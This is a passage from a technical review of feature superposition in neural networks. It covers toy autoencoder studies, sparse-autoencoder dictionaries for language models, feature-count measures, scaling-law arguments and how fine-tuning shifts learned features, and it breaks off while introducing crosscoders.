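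The result again depended on how often the features were active. When the three pairs were active at least a quarter of the time, each pair merged into one direction, and the network did not represent the difference between the partners. When they were active less than about 5% of the time, all six features kept separate directions.

Prieto and colleagues replaced these artificial pairs with the correlations in real text. They took the 10,000 most frequent words in a collection of Wikipedia articles, leaving out function words such as prepositions, and recorded which appeared in each block of 20 lines or paragraphs. This gave about 1.6 million training examples, each a list of 10,000 zeros and ones. They then trained Elhage and colleagues' tied ReLU autoencoder to reconstruct these lists.

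They explain this result by the size of the weights. A network that uses the ReLU to filter out interference needs a direction of length about 1 for every feature it represents, so its squared weights add up to roughly the number of features. A network with *m* dimensions can instead keep only the *m* directions along which the data varies most, and use the interference between words that appear together to help reconstruct them. Its squared weights then add up to only *m*. With 10,000 words and 200 dimensions, the sum is 200 instead of up to 10,000. Weight decay, a common training setting that penalises large weights, therefore favours the second solution, as does a very narrow layer.

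The trained networks fit this account. At 200 dimensions, the word directions formed clusters by meaning, such as verbs, names and sports. At 800 dimensions the clusters were weaker, but adding weight decay brought them back. In a simpler test with 12 features correlated in a ring, networks with fewer than six dimensions arranged the features in a circle. Networks with six to ten dimensions arranged them in opposite pairs, and networks with twelve made them perpendicular.

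One network could use both strategies. In an 800-dimensional network, Prieto and colleagues counted the words for which a decoder explained at least half the variance. A linear decoder was enough for the 522 most frequent words, and another 4,073 needed a nonlinear one, for a total of nearly six words per dimension.

Half the variance is a lenient standard, however, and a word can meet it through correlation with other words even if the network stores little about the word itself. "Beatles" and the surnames of the band's members met this standard in real passages, but the network reconstructed almost nothing when given one of these words alone. It was largely inferring "Beatles" from the surrounding words. Such inference lowers the reconstruction error, but it also means that a count of recoverable features includes some that the network can only infer from context.

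### Polysemantic neurons without a shortage of space

Polysemantic neurons can also appear in layers with enough neurons to give each feature its own. Lecomte and colleagues (2024) called this incidental polysemanticity. According to Shi and colleagues, random initial weights can align several features most closely with the same neuron. Training then strengthens those connections, and noise or a penalty that encourages sparse activations can keep the features on that neuron.

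Such collisions could be common. If each of 100 features settled on one of 100 neurons at random, about 63 of the features would share a neuron with at least one other. With 1,000 neurons, about 9 still would. Real training is less simple, but *Towards Uncovering How Large Language Model Works* (2024) reports a proof by Lecomte and colleagues that collisions from random initialisation can leave polysemantic neurons even when neurons outnumber features.

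The starting point can matter in other ways too. In the networks of *Engineering Monosemanticity in Toy Models* (2022), when features were very rare, the neurons' initial bias decayed further before the loss began to fall, and training then ended with fewer single-feature neurons.

These results, like the earlier example of the rotated pair of features, show that polysemantic neurons alone don't establish feature superposition. Researchers have to count the features they can recover and compare that number with *m*.

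### The compressed-computation dispute

Elhage and colleagues also trained networks to output the absolute value of every feature. This is harder than an autoencoder's task, which is only to return the values it received. Computing absolute values takes two neurons per feature if no neurons are shared. When features were rare, the networks shared neurons and still computed the function.

Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretability in Parameter Space*, trained what looked like a larger example of the same thing. Their network had 100 features but only 50 ReLU neurons, and the target for each feature $f_i$ was $f_i + \mathrm{ReLU}(f_i)$. A fixed random matrix first mapped the features into a 1,000-dimensional space. A residual connection, which carries the input past the neurons to the output, supplied $f_i$, so the neurons only had to add $\mathrm{ReLU}(f_i)$.

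The obvious solution assigns one neuron to each of 50 features and leaves out the other 50 features. In *Compressed Computation is (probably) not Computation in Superposition*, Bhagat, Molas-Medina and colleagues (2026) calculate that this solution's average squared error per feature, divided by *p*, is 0.083. The trained network did better, apparently by computing 100 functions with 50 neurons. Braun and colleagues cautiously called this "compressed computation" and suspected that it might depend less on sparsity than computation in superposition should.

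Bhagat and colleagues traced the advantage to the residual connection. A hundred random directions in 1,000 dimensions are only approximately perpendicular, so each feature arrives at the output with a little of the others mixed in. The neurons have to correct this as well as compute the ReLU. The whole set-up is equivalent to a plain network with 50 neurons and the target

$$y = \mathrm{ReLU}(f) + Mf,$$

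where $M$ contains the unwanted overlaps.

When they set $M$ to zero, the network no longer beat the obvious solution on rare features. A network trained with the mixing term lost its advantage as soon as they continued training it without that term. The loss fell steadily as they increased the size of the entries in $M$ to about 0.03, then rose beyond that. Shi and colleagues point out that these curves come from single runs without error bars, and Bhagat and colleagues could not fully explain how the network used the mixing. But the advantage disappeared without the term, which is strong evidence against the original interpretation.

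Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026) then changed the loss in *Compressed Computation under $L^4$ Loss is likely Computation in Superposition*. (Heimersheim is an author of all three papers.) They removed the residual connection, set *p* to 0.02, and trained the network to output only the ReLU of each feature. The network learned half the features and ignored the rest when trained on squared error, but learned all 100 about equally well when trained on the fourth power of the error. Exponents of 2.5, 3, 6 and 8 had the same effect. To measure how unevenly the error was spread across features, they divided the standard deviation of the features' errors by the mean. This ratio was 0.999 with squared error and at most 0.046 with the higher exponents.

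The squared-error result follows from linear algebra. The output layer is linear, so every output lies in a fixed 50-dimensional subspace of the 100-dimensional output space. When one feature is active at value 1, the correct output has a 1 in that feature's position and zeros elsewhere. There are 100 such vectors, and their squared distances from any 50-dimensional subspace add up to 50. A network that ignores half the features already reaches this total, with an error of 0 for each feature it represents and 1 for each it ignores. Sharing neurons therefore can't do better on these inputs. Even with several features active at once, it can lower the error by at most 0.75% at *p* = 0.02.

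A fourth-power loss can still favour sharing, which replaces a few large errors with many small ones. One error of 1 and a hundred errors of 0.1 have the same sum of squares, but their fourth powers add up to 1 and 0.01. The obvious solution's fourth-power loss was about 28 times that of the network that shared, but its squared error was not necessarily higher. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim do report much lower squared errors for individual features, but only on inputs where the feature is positive, which leaves out false readings of inactive features.

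The same algebra may explain why the mixing term helped. With $M$ in the target, the correct outputs vary more in some directions than in others, and failing to reproduce the directions that vary least adds less error. Bhagat and colleagues found that the neurons' weights lay mostly in the 50-dimensional subspace where $M$ has positive eigenvalues, which is where the target varies most.

These results are consistent with the autoencoder results, in which networks trained with squared error still produced sharing. Those networks had a ReLU on the output, as did the absolute-value networks, so their outputs were not confined to a subspace and small false readings could go to zero. The exponent therefore determined the result for a network with a separate linear output for each feature, but it needn't do so for others.

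Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim also worked out most of how features share neurons in their network. Each feature activates its own set of 5 to 7 neurons, and each neuron belongs to the sets of 10 to 12 features. When they moved one feature's activation values onto another feature's neurons, the strongest output switched to the second feature in every pair they tested. They then rebuilt the network from the list of neuron sets and three numbers: one weight for neurons in a feature's set, one for neurons outside it, and a scale for the decoder. The rebuilt network's loss was only 13% higher. This is good evidence that the neurons compute in superposition, though it comes from a single-layer network on one artificial task.

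### Conditions for feature superposition

Training from scratch can produce feature superposition when there are more useful features than dimensions and interference increases the loss less than leaving features out would. Independent features usually have to be rare for this to happen. If the network has a separate output for each feature that should depend on that feature alone, superposition also requires either a nonlinear output that can filter out small errors or a loss that penalises large errors much more heavily than small ones. The squaring network of Scherlis and colleagues needs neither because it produces only a single summed output. Correlated features can share dimensions even with a linear readout, particularly in narrow layers or with weight decay.

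Small networks tend to drop features rather than store them in superposition when the features are independent and often active, or when some matter far more than others. Even where superposition has the lowest loss, gradient descent may not find it. Language models train on a different loss, based on the probability they give to the next token, so the numerical thresholds from these small networks don't carry over to them.

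## Do large language models represent features in superposition?

The output layers of large language models have more token directions than dimensions, yet the models can still tell the tokens apart. The models probably also represent more abstract features, such as topics, languages and writing styles, than they have dimensions, but the evidence doesn't prove it. This is harder to establish because, unlike with the toy networks, nobody has a list of the features in a model pretrained on text, so researchers have to estimate the features before they can count them. This section covers feature superposition, not reasoning in superposition.

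*Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a review of research on the internal workings of neural networks, describes superposition in large language models as a hypothesis, not an established fact. This is mainly because polysemantic neurons can have other causes and because the methods for extracting features can return interpretable results even without superposition.

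The first reason applies especially to language models. Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Monosemanticity*, studied a small language model with a neuron that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. They also trained models in which only one neuron could be active at a time. This rules out superposition, but the neurons were still polysemantic.

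They explain why with a single on-off neuron and four equally common contexts, each followed by its own token. If the neuron fires in only one context, the model predicts that token perfectly but has to guess among three tokens the rest of the time, so its average loss is ¾ ln 3, or 0.82. If the neuron fires in two of the contexts, the model always guesses between two tokens, and its loss is ln 2, or 0.69. Next-token training can therefore favour a polysemantic neuron even when superposition is impossible.

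### How a sparse autoencoder works

Researchers therefore look for feature directions instead of inspecting neurons, and their main tool is the sparse autoencoder. They run a language model on a large amount of text and record the hidden vectors *h* at one layer. Then, without changing the language model, they train a second network, the autoencoder, to rebuild each vector from a few directions in a large learned dictionary.

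The encoder computes a value for each of the *D* entries in the dictionary:

$$z_i = \mathrm{ReLU}(e_i \cdot h + b_i).$$

The decoder then adds up the entries' directions $d_i$, weighted by these values, along with a constant vector $c$:

$$\hat h = c + \sum_{i=1}^{D} z_i d_i.$$

This has the same form as the earlier weighted sum of feature directions, with $z_i$ estimating a feature's value and $d_i$ estimating its direction. Papers usually call the entries "features", but an entry might not match any feature the model represents.

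Training minimises

$$\lVert h - \hat h \rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_i z_i \lVert d_i \rVert.$$

The first term is the reconstruction error, and the second is a penalty on activity that leaves most entries at zero on any given token. Templeton and colleagues include the length of $d_i$ in the penalty because training could otherwise reduce the penalty by making the values smaller and the directions longer.

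Without the penalty, training could not choose between combinations that produce the same vector, such as (1, 0, 0) and (1.5, 0.5, 0.5) in the earlier example of three directions 120 degrees apart. The penalty is λ for the first and 2.5λ for the second, so training favours the combination with one active entry. The penalty also makes the autoencoder slightly underestimate values. If a single active entry should have the value 1 and its direction has length 1, the loss is $(1 - z)^2 + \lambda z$, which is lowest at $z = 1 - \lambda/2$.

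Bricken and colleagues chose a sparse autoencoder partly because it is a fairly weak decoder. They worried that a stronger method, closer to basis pursuit, might recover features that the language model can't access. A sparse autoencoder resembles the layers inside a transformer, so it should separate overlapping features about as well as those layers do.

### What the dictionaries contain

Bricken and colleagues studied a language model with a single transformer layer and 512 neurons. They pretrained it on 100 billion tokens of general text, then trained autoencoders on 8 billion of its activation vectors, with dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 entries. They looked most closely at the autoencoder with 4,096 entries. Of these, 168 were never active in 100 million examples, and another 292 were active less than once in a million. That leaves 3,636 entries, or about seven per neuron.

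One dictionary entry responds to Arabic script, which makes up 0.13% of the training tokens but 81% of the tokens on which the entry is active. Where the entry's value is above 5, the share rises to 98%. The neuron whose activity best matches the entry responds to a mixture of non-English languages, of which Arabic is a small part. When Bricken and colleagues removed the entry's contribution from the layer, the model became worse at predicting Arabic characters. They also pretrained a second transformer from different random weights, and its dictionary contained an entry whose activity correlated at 0.91 with the first entry's.

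The researchers picked these examples because they were easy to test. To assess a broader sample, one of them scored 162 entries and neurons without knowing which were which. The median score was 12 for the entries and 0 for the neurons, where a score above 8 meant "quite interpretable" and 0 meant that he couldn't form a guess.

Templeton and colleagues applied the method to the middle layer of the fine-tuned Claude 3 Sonnet and say that it also works on the pretrained base model. Some entries responded to the same concept in several languages and in images, even though the autoencoders were trained only on text. Increasing an entry's value could change the model's output in a way that matched the entry's interpretation.

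| Layer | Width | Dictionary entries | Entries in use |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-layer transformer (Bricken and colleagues) | 512 | 4,096 | 3,636 |
| Claude 3 Sonnet, middle layer (Templeton and colleagues) | not published | 1,048,576 | about 1.0 million |
| Same layer | not published | 4,194,304 | about 2.7 million |
| Same layer | not published | 33,554,432 | about 11.7 million |

The last column leaves out entries that were never active in a large sample of text and, for the small model, the 292 very rare ones. Anthropic has not published the width of Claude 3 Sonnet, but hidden vectors in language models usually have thousands of dimensions, not millions.

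If each entry were a feature, the earlier width formulas would give some idea of how the model could read them. Fewer than 300 entries were active on an average token. With *k* = 300 and *n* = 34 million, *k* log *n* is about 5,200, while *k*² alone is 90,000. Ignoring the unknown constants, a layer with several thousand dimensions could be wide enough for linear readouts that work on typical inputs, but not for ones that work on every combination of 300 features.

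The dictionaries also leave part of each model unexplained. In the small model, replacing the layer's activations with the 4,096-entry dictionary's reconstruction kept 79% of the layer's improvement in loss, and the largest dictionary kept 94.5%. For Claude 3 Sonnet, the reconstructions explained at least 65% of the variance. The missing part may contain rarer features, but it could also contain structure that doesn't fit a sparse sum of directions.

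### Why a dictionary's size is not a feature count

The researcher chooses the number of dictionary entries, *D*, before training, so having eight times as many entries as dimensions does not by itself reveal anything about the model. The number of entries in use is more informative, but it also depends on *D*. In Claude 3 Sonnet, a dictionary 32 times larger had about 11 times as many entries in use, with no sign of levelling off.

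One reason is that entries split as the dictionary grows. In the small model, the dictionary with 512 entries had one for base64, a way of writing data as letters and digits. The dictionary with 4,096 entries had three. One preferred letters, another preferred digits, and the third responded to base64 that encodes ordinary text. These distinctions are real, and at least some affect the model's predictions. For example, the entry for digits gives less support to another digit coming next, because the tokenizer would have merged two adjacent digits into one token. Bricken and colleagues conjecture that there is an ideal set of features, which small dictionaries summarise and larger ones approach, but they haven't found where the splitting stops.

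The penalty can also create entries for combinations of features. Bricken and colleagues found over a hundred entries in one dictionary that mainly respond to "the" in different contexts, such as mathematical writing. If a model has perpendicular directions of length 1 for "the" and "mathematics", and both are active at value 1, two separate entries incur a penalty of 2, but a single entry pointing between them incurs only √2, or about 1.41. With enough spare entries, the autoencoder can reduce the penalty by adding one for the combination. In this way, 100 token directions and 100 context directions could fill a dictionary with 10,000 entries, although the model needs only 200 dimensions to represent those 200 directions without overlap.

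This is a concrete example of the second objection from Barez and colleagues, because interpretable entries can outnumber dimensions in a layer with no superposition. The objection is weaker for the Arabic entry, which doesn't look like a combination of two more basic features. The dictionaries would be evidence of superposition only if researchers showed that more than *m* of the entries can't be reduced to such combinations.

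### Random networks and barely trained dictionaries

An autoencoder might also find patterns that come from the text rather than from what the model has learned. To test this, Bricken and colleagues shuffled the values within each weight matrix of their transformer, which kept the same set of values but destroyed what the model had learned. They then trained a new dictionary on the shuffled model. Many of the dictionary's entries responded to a single token, such as "file" or a full stop. Others responded to seemingly arbitrary parts of recognisable contexts, such as computer code, and the researchers couldn't find a sensible interpretation for them.

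A network with random weights can produce interpretable entries, probably because each token still has its own distinctive vector. An interpretable entry alone therefore doesn't show that training produced the feature. But the more complex entries disappeared with random weights, which suggests that they depended on what the model had learned. The researchers tested one small model and judged the results by inspection.

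A more recent experiment weakened the dictionary instead of the model. Shi and colleagues report that Korznikov and colleagues (2026) trained sparse autoencoders whose directions could barely move from their random starting points. These autoencoders scored close to fully trained ones on several standard evaluations. Such evaluations measure, for example, how well a description in words predicts when a dictionary entry is active, and how an edit along the entry's direction changes the model's output.

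A high score on these tests therefore doesn't show that the autoencoder has found the model's own directions. A random direction might score well because it overlaps with useful ones, or because the encoder has learned when to activate it. Evidence from interventions is weaker for the same reason. Removing the Arabic entry, for example, shows that its direction carries information the model uses to predict Arabic, but removing a nearby direction might have had much the same effect. The match between two separately pretrained models is also limited evidence, because both were trained on the same kind of text. A dictionary can therefore look convincing without giving the right directions or the right number of them, though none of this is evidence against feature superposition.

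### An entropy-based measure

Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues (2025), in *Superposition as Lossy Compression*, try to get a more stable number by weighting entries according to how much the layer uses them. They add up each entry's activity over many inputs and divide by the total for all entries, which gives a share $q_i$. The number of effective features is the exponential of the entropy of these shares:

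$$F = \exp\Big(-\sum_i q_i \ln q_i\Big), \qquad \psi = \frac{F}{m}.$$

Four equally active entries give *F* = 4. If one entry accounts for 97% of the activity and the other three for 1% each, *F* is only about 1.2. Bereska and colleagues interpret *F* as the number of neurons the layer would need to represent the same features without interference, so ψ above 1 indicates superposition.

They tested the measure on 100 toy autoencoders with 20 features and 5 neurons, where they could also estimate the degree of superposition directly from the weights. The two estimates had a correlation of 0.94. In transformers that reverse or sort short sequences, ψ stayed at or below 1. When the researchers forced these networks into fewer dimensions, the networks stopped working and ψ still did not rise above 1. Features in these tasks are active on most inputs, so the result fits the toy-model finding that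 features usually have to be rare to share dimensions.

Bereska and colleagues used existing dictionaries to study Pythia-70M, a small model pretrained on general text. At the most crowded layer, 21,000 dictionary entries were active at least sometimes. The paper's text reports 5,600 effective features at that layer, but one of its figures shows 10,000, or 20 per neuron. Both numbers are far above one per neuron. The count rose in the early layers, fell in the middle ones and rose again before a final drop.

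The measure shares the problems of the dictionary it is computed from. *F* can be anything up to *D*, so entries for combinations such as "the" in mathematics would raise *F* even if the model had no superposition. In a test on small networks, the count levelled off as the dictionary grew if the sparsity penalty was strong enough, but kept growing if the penalty was weak. Bereska and colleagues recommend using the measure to compare networks analysed in the same way, not as an absolute count. The Pythia result is therefore weak evidence that ψ is above 1, but the differences between layers are more believable.

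Feature counts can also be compared over the course of training. Bereska and colleagues tracked the number of effective features as a small network learned modular addition, in which numbers wrap around as on a clock. The network first memorised its training examples, then abruptly began to solve new ones. The number of effective features fell sharply at that point, perhaps because a compact rule had replaced many memorised cases. Feature counts therefore don't always grow during training, although this network learned arithmetic, not language.

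### Token directions and the fall of loss with width

Another approach avoids dictionaries by using features that researchers already know. *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling* (Liu, Liu and Gore, 2025) treats each token in the vocabulary as a feature. A token's direction is its row in the output layer's weight matrix, which the model uses to score that token as the next one. The paper examines pretrained models from four families (OPT, GPT-2, Qwen2.5 and Pythia), with about 100 million to 70 billion parameters. No row had a length of zero, so the models represented every token, even though their vocabularies were much larger than *m*.

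Liu and colleagues then scaled every row to length 1 and averaged the squared inner products between pairs. The average fell roughly as 1/*m*, although the data were too noisy for them to fit a line. This shows that the directions overlap, as they must, but it is weak evidence about what training does. Random directions also have an average squared overlap of 1/*m*, so an untrained output layer would give a similar result.

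Training makes the directions readable. Depending on the context, a pretrained model can give most of the probability to any of thousands of tokens, which is more than GPT-2's 768 dimensions. This satisfies both parts of the definition of superposition, overlap and recovery. But it is the easiest possible case, because only one token comes next. If only one feature is active at a time, even a plane can hold any number of features, spaced around a circle. We can't infer from this whether a middle layer can represent hundreds of abstract features at once, out of millions.

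Liu and colleagues also used superposition to predict how loss should fall as a model's width $m$ grows. They used a version of the toy autoencoder in which some features are more common than others, and controlled the amount of superposition with weight decay. With weak superposition, the network represents the most common features and drops the rest, so its loss depends on how common the dropped features are. If the $i$-th most common feature has a frequency proportional to $1/i^{\alpha}$, with $\alpha$ above 1, the loss falls as $1/m^{\alpha - 1}$. With strong superposition, the network represents every feature and the loss comes from interference. This loss falls as $1/m$ because the squared overlaps between feature vectors shrink at that rate.

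The trained toy networks followed this pattern. Under strong superposition, three very different frequency distributions gave exponents of 1.01, 1.0 and 0.89. The pattern failed only when a few features were far more common than the others.

Liu and colleagues then measured the loss of the pretrained models on four collections of text and fitted

$$L = \frac{C}{m^{a}} + L_0,$$

with the same *C* and *a* for all models and a separate constant $L_0$ for each combination of model family and text collection. They found *a* = 0.91 ± 0.04. From published results for another family, Chinchilla, they inferred 0.88 ± 0.06. An exponent of 0.91 means that doubling the width removes about 47% of the part of the loss that depends on width, close to the 50% that the theory predicts. Token frequencies have an α close to 1, so if models simply dropped the rarer tokens, the loss should fall much more slowly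 than this.

The agreement is striking, but wider models also tend to be deeper and have more parameters. In the Chinchilla models, the number of parameters grows as about $m^{2.52}$, so a model twice as wide has nearly six times as many. Liu and colleagues recognise that some of the loss must come from processing across layers. They suggest that this part falls at a similar rate because developers keep depth and width in balance, but they don't measure it separately. They also mention an earlier theory that predicts the same 1/*m* law from the averaging of noise, although they think it applies mainly to models with more parameters than they need.

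In *The Model Shape Behind Scaling Laws*, Sun, Yang and colleagues (2026) varied depth and width separately across 152 shapes of small language model, with 300,000 to 50 million parameters. In their fit, the best depth grew as about the 0.46 power of the number of parameters. If the ratio between the parts of a layer stays fixed, width would then grow as about the 0.27 power. Both therefore matter, which makes it harder to attribute the fall in loss to superposition alone. The fit across model families supports the theory of Liu and colleagues, but a direct test would have to change the amount of superposition in a language model while keeping its size fixed.

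### Can superposition and universal features both be right?

Katta (2024), in *On Implications of Scaling Laws on Feature Superposition*, uses scaling laws to argue that two popular ideas can't both be true. The first is that superposition within layers fully explains how models represent features. The second is that features are universal, meaning that two models with the same training data and equal performance learn the same ones.

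The argument starts from the finding that a transformer's performance depends mainly on its number of parameters, and only weakly on its shape. Suppose model B is twice as wide as model A but has a quarter as many layers. The number of parameters is roughly proportional to the number of layers times the width squared, so both models have about the same number. But B has only half as many neurons. If both models learn the same features, B has to represent twice as many features per neuron.

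Katta then uses a result from compressed sensing that limits packing by how rare the features are:

$$\frac{n}{m} \le \frac{\text{constant}}{p \ln(1/p)}.$$

On this view, B's denser packing requires rarer features. But how often a feature occurs depends on the data, which is the same for both models. So either the models have different features, or superposition within layers doesn't fully explain how they represent features. Katta doesn't offer a solution, but suggests that features might spread across layers, or that a different scheme might let the number of features grow with the square of the width.

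The weak step is treating an upper limit as if models always reached it. With *p* = 0.01 and a constant of 1, the limit is about 22 features per dimension. If A packs 5 per dimension and B packs 10, both are within the limit and can have identical features. It is also a mistake to divide the features among the layers as if each feature appeared in only one. Transformer layers add to a vector that passes through the whole network, so the same feature can remain present in many layers.

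Katta is right, though, that something tied to the number of parameters seems to limit performance, and storage in superposition doesn't explain this limit. It could be a limit on how many features a model can compute. Adler and Shavit's bound on that number grows almost as fast as the square of the width, so its sum over layers is almost the same for A and B. If this carries over to language models, both could have room to store more features than they can compute, and superposition would no longer conflict with universality.

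### Features that are not single directions

Counting directions also assumes that features are directions. Barez and colleagues list several reported counterexamples, including features that occupy more than one dimension. For example, Engels and colleagues found that language models arrange some concepts of time in circles, a result Bereska and colleagues also mention.

If a layer represents the time of day as a point on a circle, it uses two dimensions and no superposition. A sparse autoencoder can only add up directions, so it has to cover the circle with entries such as "around 3 p.m.". With eight entries, the penalty is 8% larger for a time halfway between two entries than for a time exactly on one. With 24 entries, the difference is less than 1%. Adding entries therefore lowers the penalty, and if the autoencoder uses them evenly, the entropy-based measure gives 8 or 24 effective features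 for the same two dimensions.

Whether the layer has features in superposition then depends on what counts as a feature. "It is about 3 p.m." and "it is about 6 p.m." could be separate features with overlapping directions, or two values of a single two-dimensional feature. The second description is simpler and explains why nearby times have similar vectors.

Bricken and colleagues point to one case in which Li and colleagues seemed to find features that were not directions, until Nanda and colleagues redescribed the same features in a way that made them linear. Circular features may be harder to redescribe as single directions. But superposition only requires more than *m* features to be directions, and simple linear probes do work for many concepts. A multidimensional feature can also share space with other features when its plane overlaps with their directions or planes. Counts based on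 single directions would then be wrong, even if the model does represent more than it can fit without interference.

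## What does fine-tuning do to the features a model already has?

If a pretrained model has feature superposition, fine-tuning probably doesn't remove it. Fine-tuning doesn't change the number of dimensions, *m*, so superposition would disappear only if the model lost enough features for each remaining one to have its own dimension. Most of the evidence suggests that the model keeps its features and activates them in different contexts. It is much less clear how far fine-tuning also moves the feature directions, thereby changing which features interfere with each other.

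Researchers can compare only estimates of the two models' features. They either apply a dictionary learned from the original model to the fine-tuned one, or learn a single dictionary for both.

### Reusing the base model's dictionary

A base model has been pretrained but not fine-tuned. To test whether its feature directions still work after fine-tuning, researchers freeze a sparse autoencoder trained on the base model and run it on the fine-tuned model's hidden vectors. They measure how much of the variance in those vectors the autoencoder explains, and how much worse the fine-tuned model predicts text when the autoencoder's reconstructions replace the original vectors.

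In *SAEs (usually) Transfer Between Base and Chat Models*, Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024) tested base models' dictionaries on chat models, which are fine-tuned to follow instructions and hold conversations. On the chat version of Mistral-7B, the base model's dictionary gave almost the same prediction loss as one trained on the chat model, although it needed more active entries. The result was similar for Qwen 1.5 0.5B, but the base dictionary failed on the first version of Gemma 2B, whose base and chat weights differ by an unusually large amount. These tests left out the longest hidden vectors, which the dictionaries rebuilt badly. Those vectors were under 1% of the total and mostly came at the start of a text. For Mistral, training the base dictionary on another 5 million tokens repaired it, whereas training a new one took 800 million.

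A course project, *Do Sparse Autoencoders (SAEs) transfer across base and finetuned language models?*, ran similar tests on models fine-tuned for narrower purposes, a Mistral-7B for mathematics and a Gemma 2B for Python code:

| Measure | Mistral-7B, mathematics | Gemma 2B, Python |
|---|---|---|
| Average cosine similarity of hidden vectors before and after | 0.96 | 0.67 |
| Variance explained, base model | 0.68 | 0.97 |
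| Variance explained, fine-tuned model | 0.58 | −10.27 |
| Added loss from rebuilt vectors, base model | 0.15 | 0.51 |
| Added loss from rebuilt vectors, fine-tuned model | 0.16 | 4.21 |
| Average correlation of an entry's activity before and after | 0.96 | 0.39 |

A score of −10.27 means that the squared error was more than eleven times the variance, so always returning the average vector would have given a far smaller error. But the Python model came from the chat version of Gemma 2B, for which the base dictionary had already failed, so the comparison covers two rounds of fine-tuning. Even so, about 10% of the sampled entries had a correlation above 0.8. The dictionaries were tested on the kind of text they were trained on, not on mathematics or code, so the good Mistral result may not hold on mathematical problems.

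A dictionary learned from the original model can fail on the fine-tuned model even if the features are still there. For example, if fine-tuning rotated every hidden vector in the same way, the superposition would be unchanged, but the old dictionary would no longer fit.

A dictionary can also transfer well while missing features that fine-tuning added. Suppose a new feature is active on one token in a thousand and accounts for a fifth of the variance on those tokens. Missing it completely would leave only an extra 0.02% of the total variance unexplained. Successful transfer is good evidence that most of the old directions remain useful, but it does little to rule out new features.

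### Old features in new contexts

Galichin, Korznikov and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Drift*, separated the effect of changing the model from the effect of changing the text. They trained dictionaries with 65,536 entries on six base models from the Gemma 2, Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 families, at three depths each. Switching from ordinary text to conversations raised the unexplained variance by about 5%. Switching from the base model to the chat model added another 2 to 3%, so most of the loss in quality came from the change in text. The Qwen models showed hardly any loss, perhaps because their pretraining already included many conversations.

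The dictionaries could have transferred because the hidden vectors had barely changed. To check, Galichin and colleagues looked only at tokens where the two models' vectors had a cosine similarity below 0.9, which were 13 to 17% of tokens, depending on depth. On these tokens, the dictionary's reconstruction of the chat model's vector was still closer to that vector than the base model's vector was, with 0.3 to 0.7 times the squared error.

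However, different entries were active in the two models. The number active in both, divided by the number active in either, was between 0.1 and 0.5. If each model had 100 active entries, a ratio of one third would mean they shared 50. Galichin and colleagues call this feature drift, meaning that fine-tuning changes when existing features are active instead of creating new ones. Some of the difference may be less meaningful, because large dictionaries often split one feature among several similar entries, and a small change in the hidden vector can change which of them is active.

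They also examined how the chat version of Gemma 2 2B refuses harmful requests. Only 5 of the 64 dictionary entries that responded most strongly to such requests in the chat model were also among the top 64 in the base model. A combination of the chat model's 64 entries could control refusal, while one made from the base model's 64 mostly could not. This supports the idea that fine-tuning gives existing directions a new use. But the successful combination accounted for only about a quarter of the squared length of the direction that controls refusal, so the rest could involve something the base dictionary doesn't contain.

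Chopra (2026), in *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning*, found a similar contrast between stable vectors and changing entries. He fine-tuned four copies of the instruction-tuned Gemma 3 1B, each on a different task: logical inference, arithmetic problems, refusal of harmful requests, and tool calling. The experiment therefore measures a second round of fine-tuning, not the first one after pretraining. Each copy trained on 2,000 examples, except the tool-calling copy, which trained on 50.

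On unseen examples of each task, the hidden vectors kept a cosine similarity of at least 0.96 with the originals at all three layers checked. The lists of dictionary values changed much more. For logical inference, their similarity to the original lists was 0.87 at layer 7, 0.83 at layer 13 and 0.56 at layer 22 of 26. At layer 22, it was 0.71 for both arithmetic and refusal, and 0.87 for tool calling. The similarity of the lists fell steadily as training continued.

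Hidden vectors can stay similar while their active dictionary entries change, partly because the vectors often have a large component in common. If 80% of a vector's squared length came from a component that never changed, an overall similarity of 0.96 would leave a similarity of only 0.8 for the rest. The autoencoder also sets values below a threshold to zero, so a slight change can switch an entry on or off. A random change of the same size would also change some of the active entries, and without that comparison it is hard to say how much 0.56 reflects a meaningful reorganisation. Because the dictionary was frozen, the result shows that different entries became active but doesn't show that the feature directions moved.

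The change in the vectors was simpler in the early layer than in the late one. Depending on the task, a single direction accounted for 68 to 89% of the variance in that change at layer 7, and 17 to 33% at layer 22.

### A one-layer model that seemed to lose most of its features

Horn and Elliott (2024) got a result that looks very different in *Tracking Universal Features Through Fine-Tuning and Model Merging*. They trained a one-layer transformer from scratch on equal amounts of English text and Python code, then fine-tuned one copy on the programming language Lua and another on simple children's stories. They trained a separate sparse autoencoder for each model, with 16 times as many entries as the layer's 1,024 neurons.

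A feature counted as persisting if its activity had a correlation above 0.8 with that of an entry in the fine-tuned model's dictionary. Only 959 features, about 6% of a dictionary with 16,384 entries, persisted into either fine-tuned model. The researchers also merged the two fine-tuned models, and many of the persisting features that survived the merge responded to punctuation or formatting.

One feature that persisted responds to variable assignments, such as the "=" in a line of code. Its versions in the different models had an average correlation of 85%. Another feature, which disappeared during fine-tuning on Lua, responds to the "except" clauses that handle errors in Python. Lua has no such clauses, so the feature was of little use there. But its closest match in the Lua model, with a correlation of 41%, still responded to "except", along with many other tokens. The feature may have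 become less specific without being lost entirely.

The 6% figure probably exaggerates how much fine-tuning removed. Separately trained dictionaries can divide the same hidden vectors into different entries, so many entries would fail to match even if the model hadn't changed. Horn and Elliott also trained each autoencoder on a different mixture of text. Interpreting the figure requires knowing how many entries match between two dictionaries trained on the same model. The fine-tuning was also heavy for such a small model. Fine-tuning usually takes far less computation than pretraining, but all the experiments together used just under half a billion tokens, of which about 336 million went into the base model.

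### One dictionary for two models

A crosscoder avoids the problem of matching separate dictionaries. Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing*, introduced it in what they described as a preliminary research update. It takes the hidden vectors that a base model and a chat model produce for the same text and calculates one shared list of values, $z_i$. Each entry has two directions, one for each model:

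$$\hat h^{\text{base}} = c^{\text{base}} + \sum_i z_i\, d_i^{\text{base}}, \qquad \hat h^{\text{chat}} = c^{\text{chat}} + \sum_i z_i\, d_i^{\text{chat}}.$$

Training minimises the reconstruction errors for both models plus a penalty,

$$\lambda \sum_i z_i \big(\lVert d_i^{\text{base}}\rVert + \lVert d_i^{\text{chat}}\rVert\big).$$

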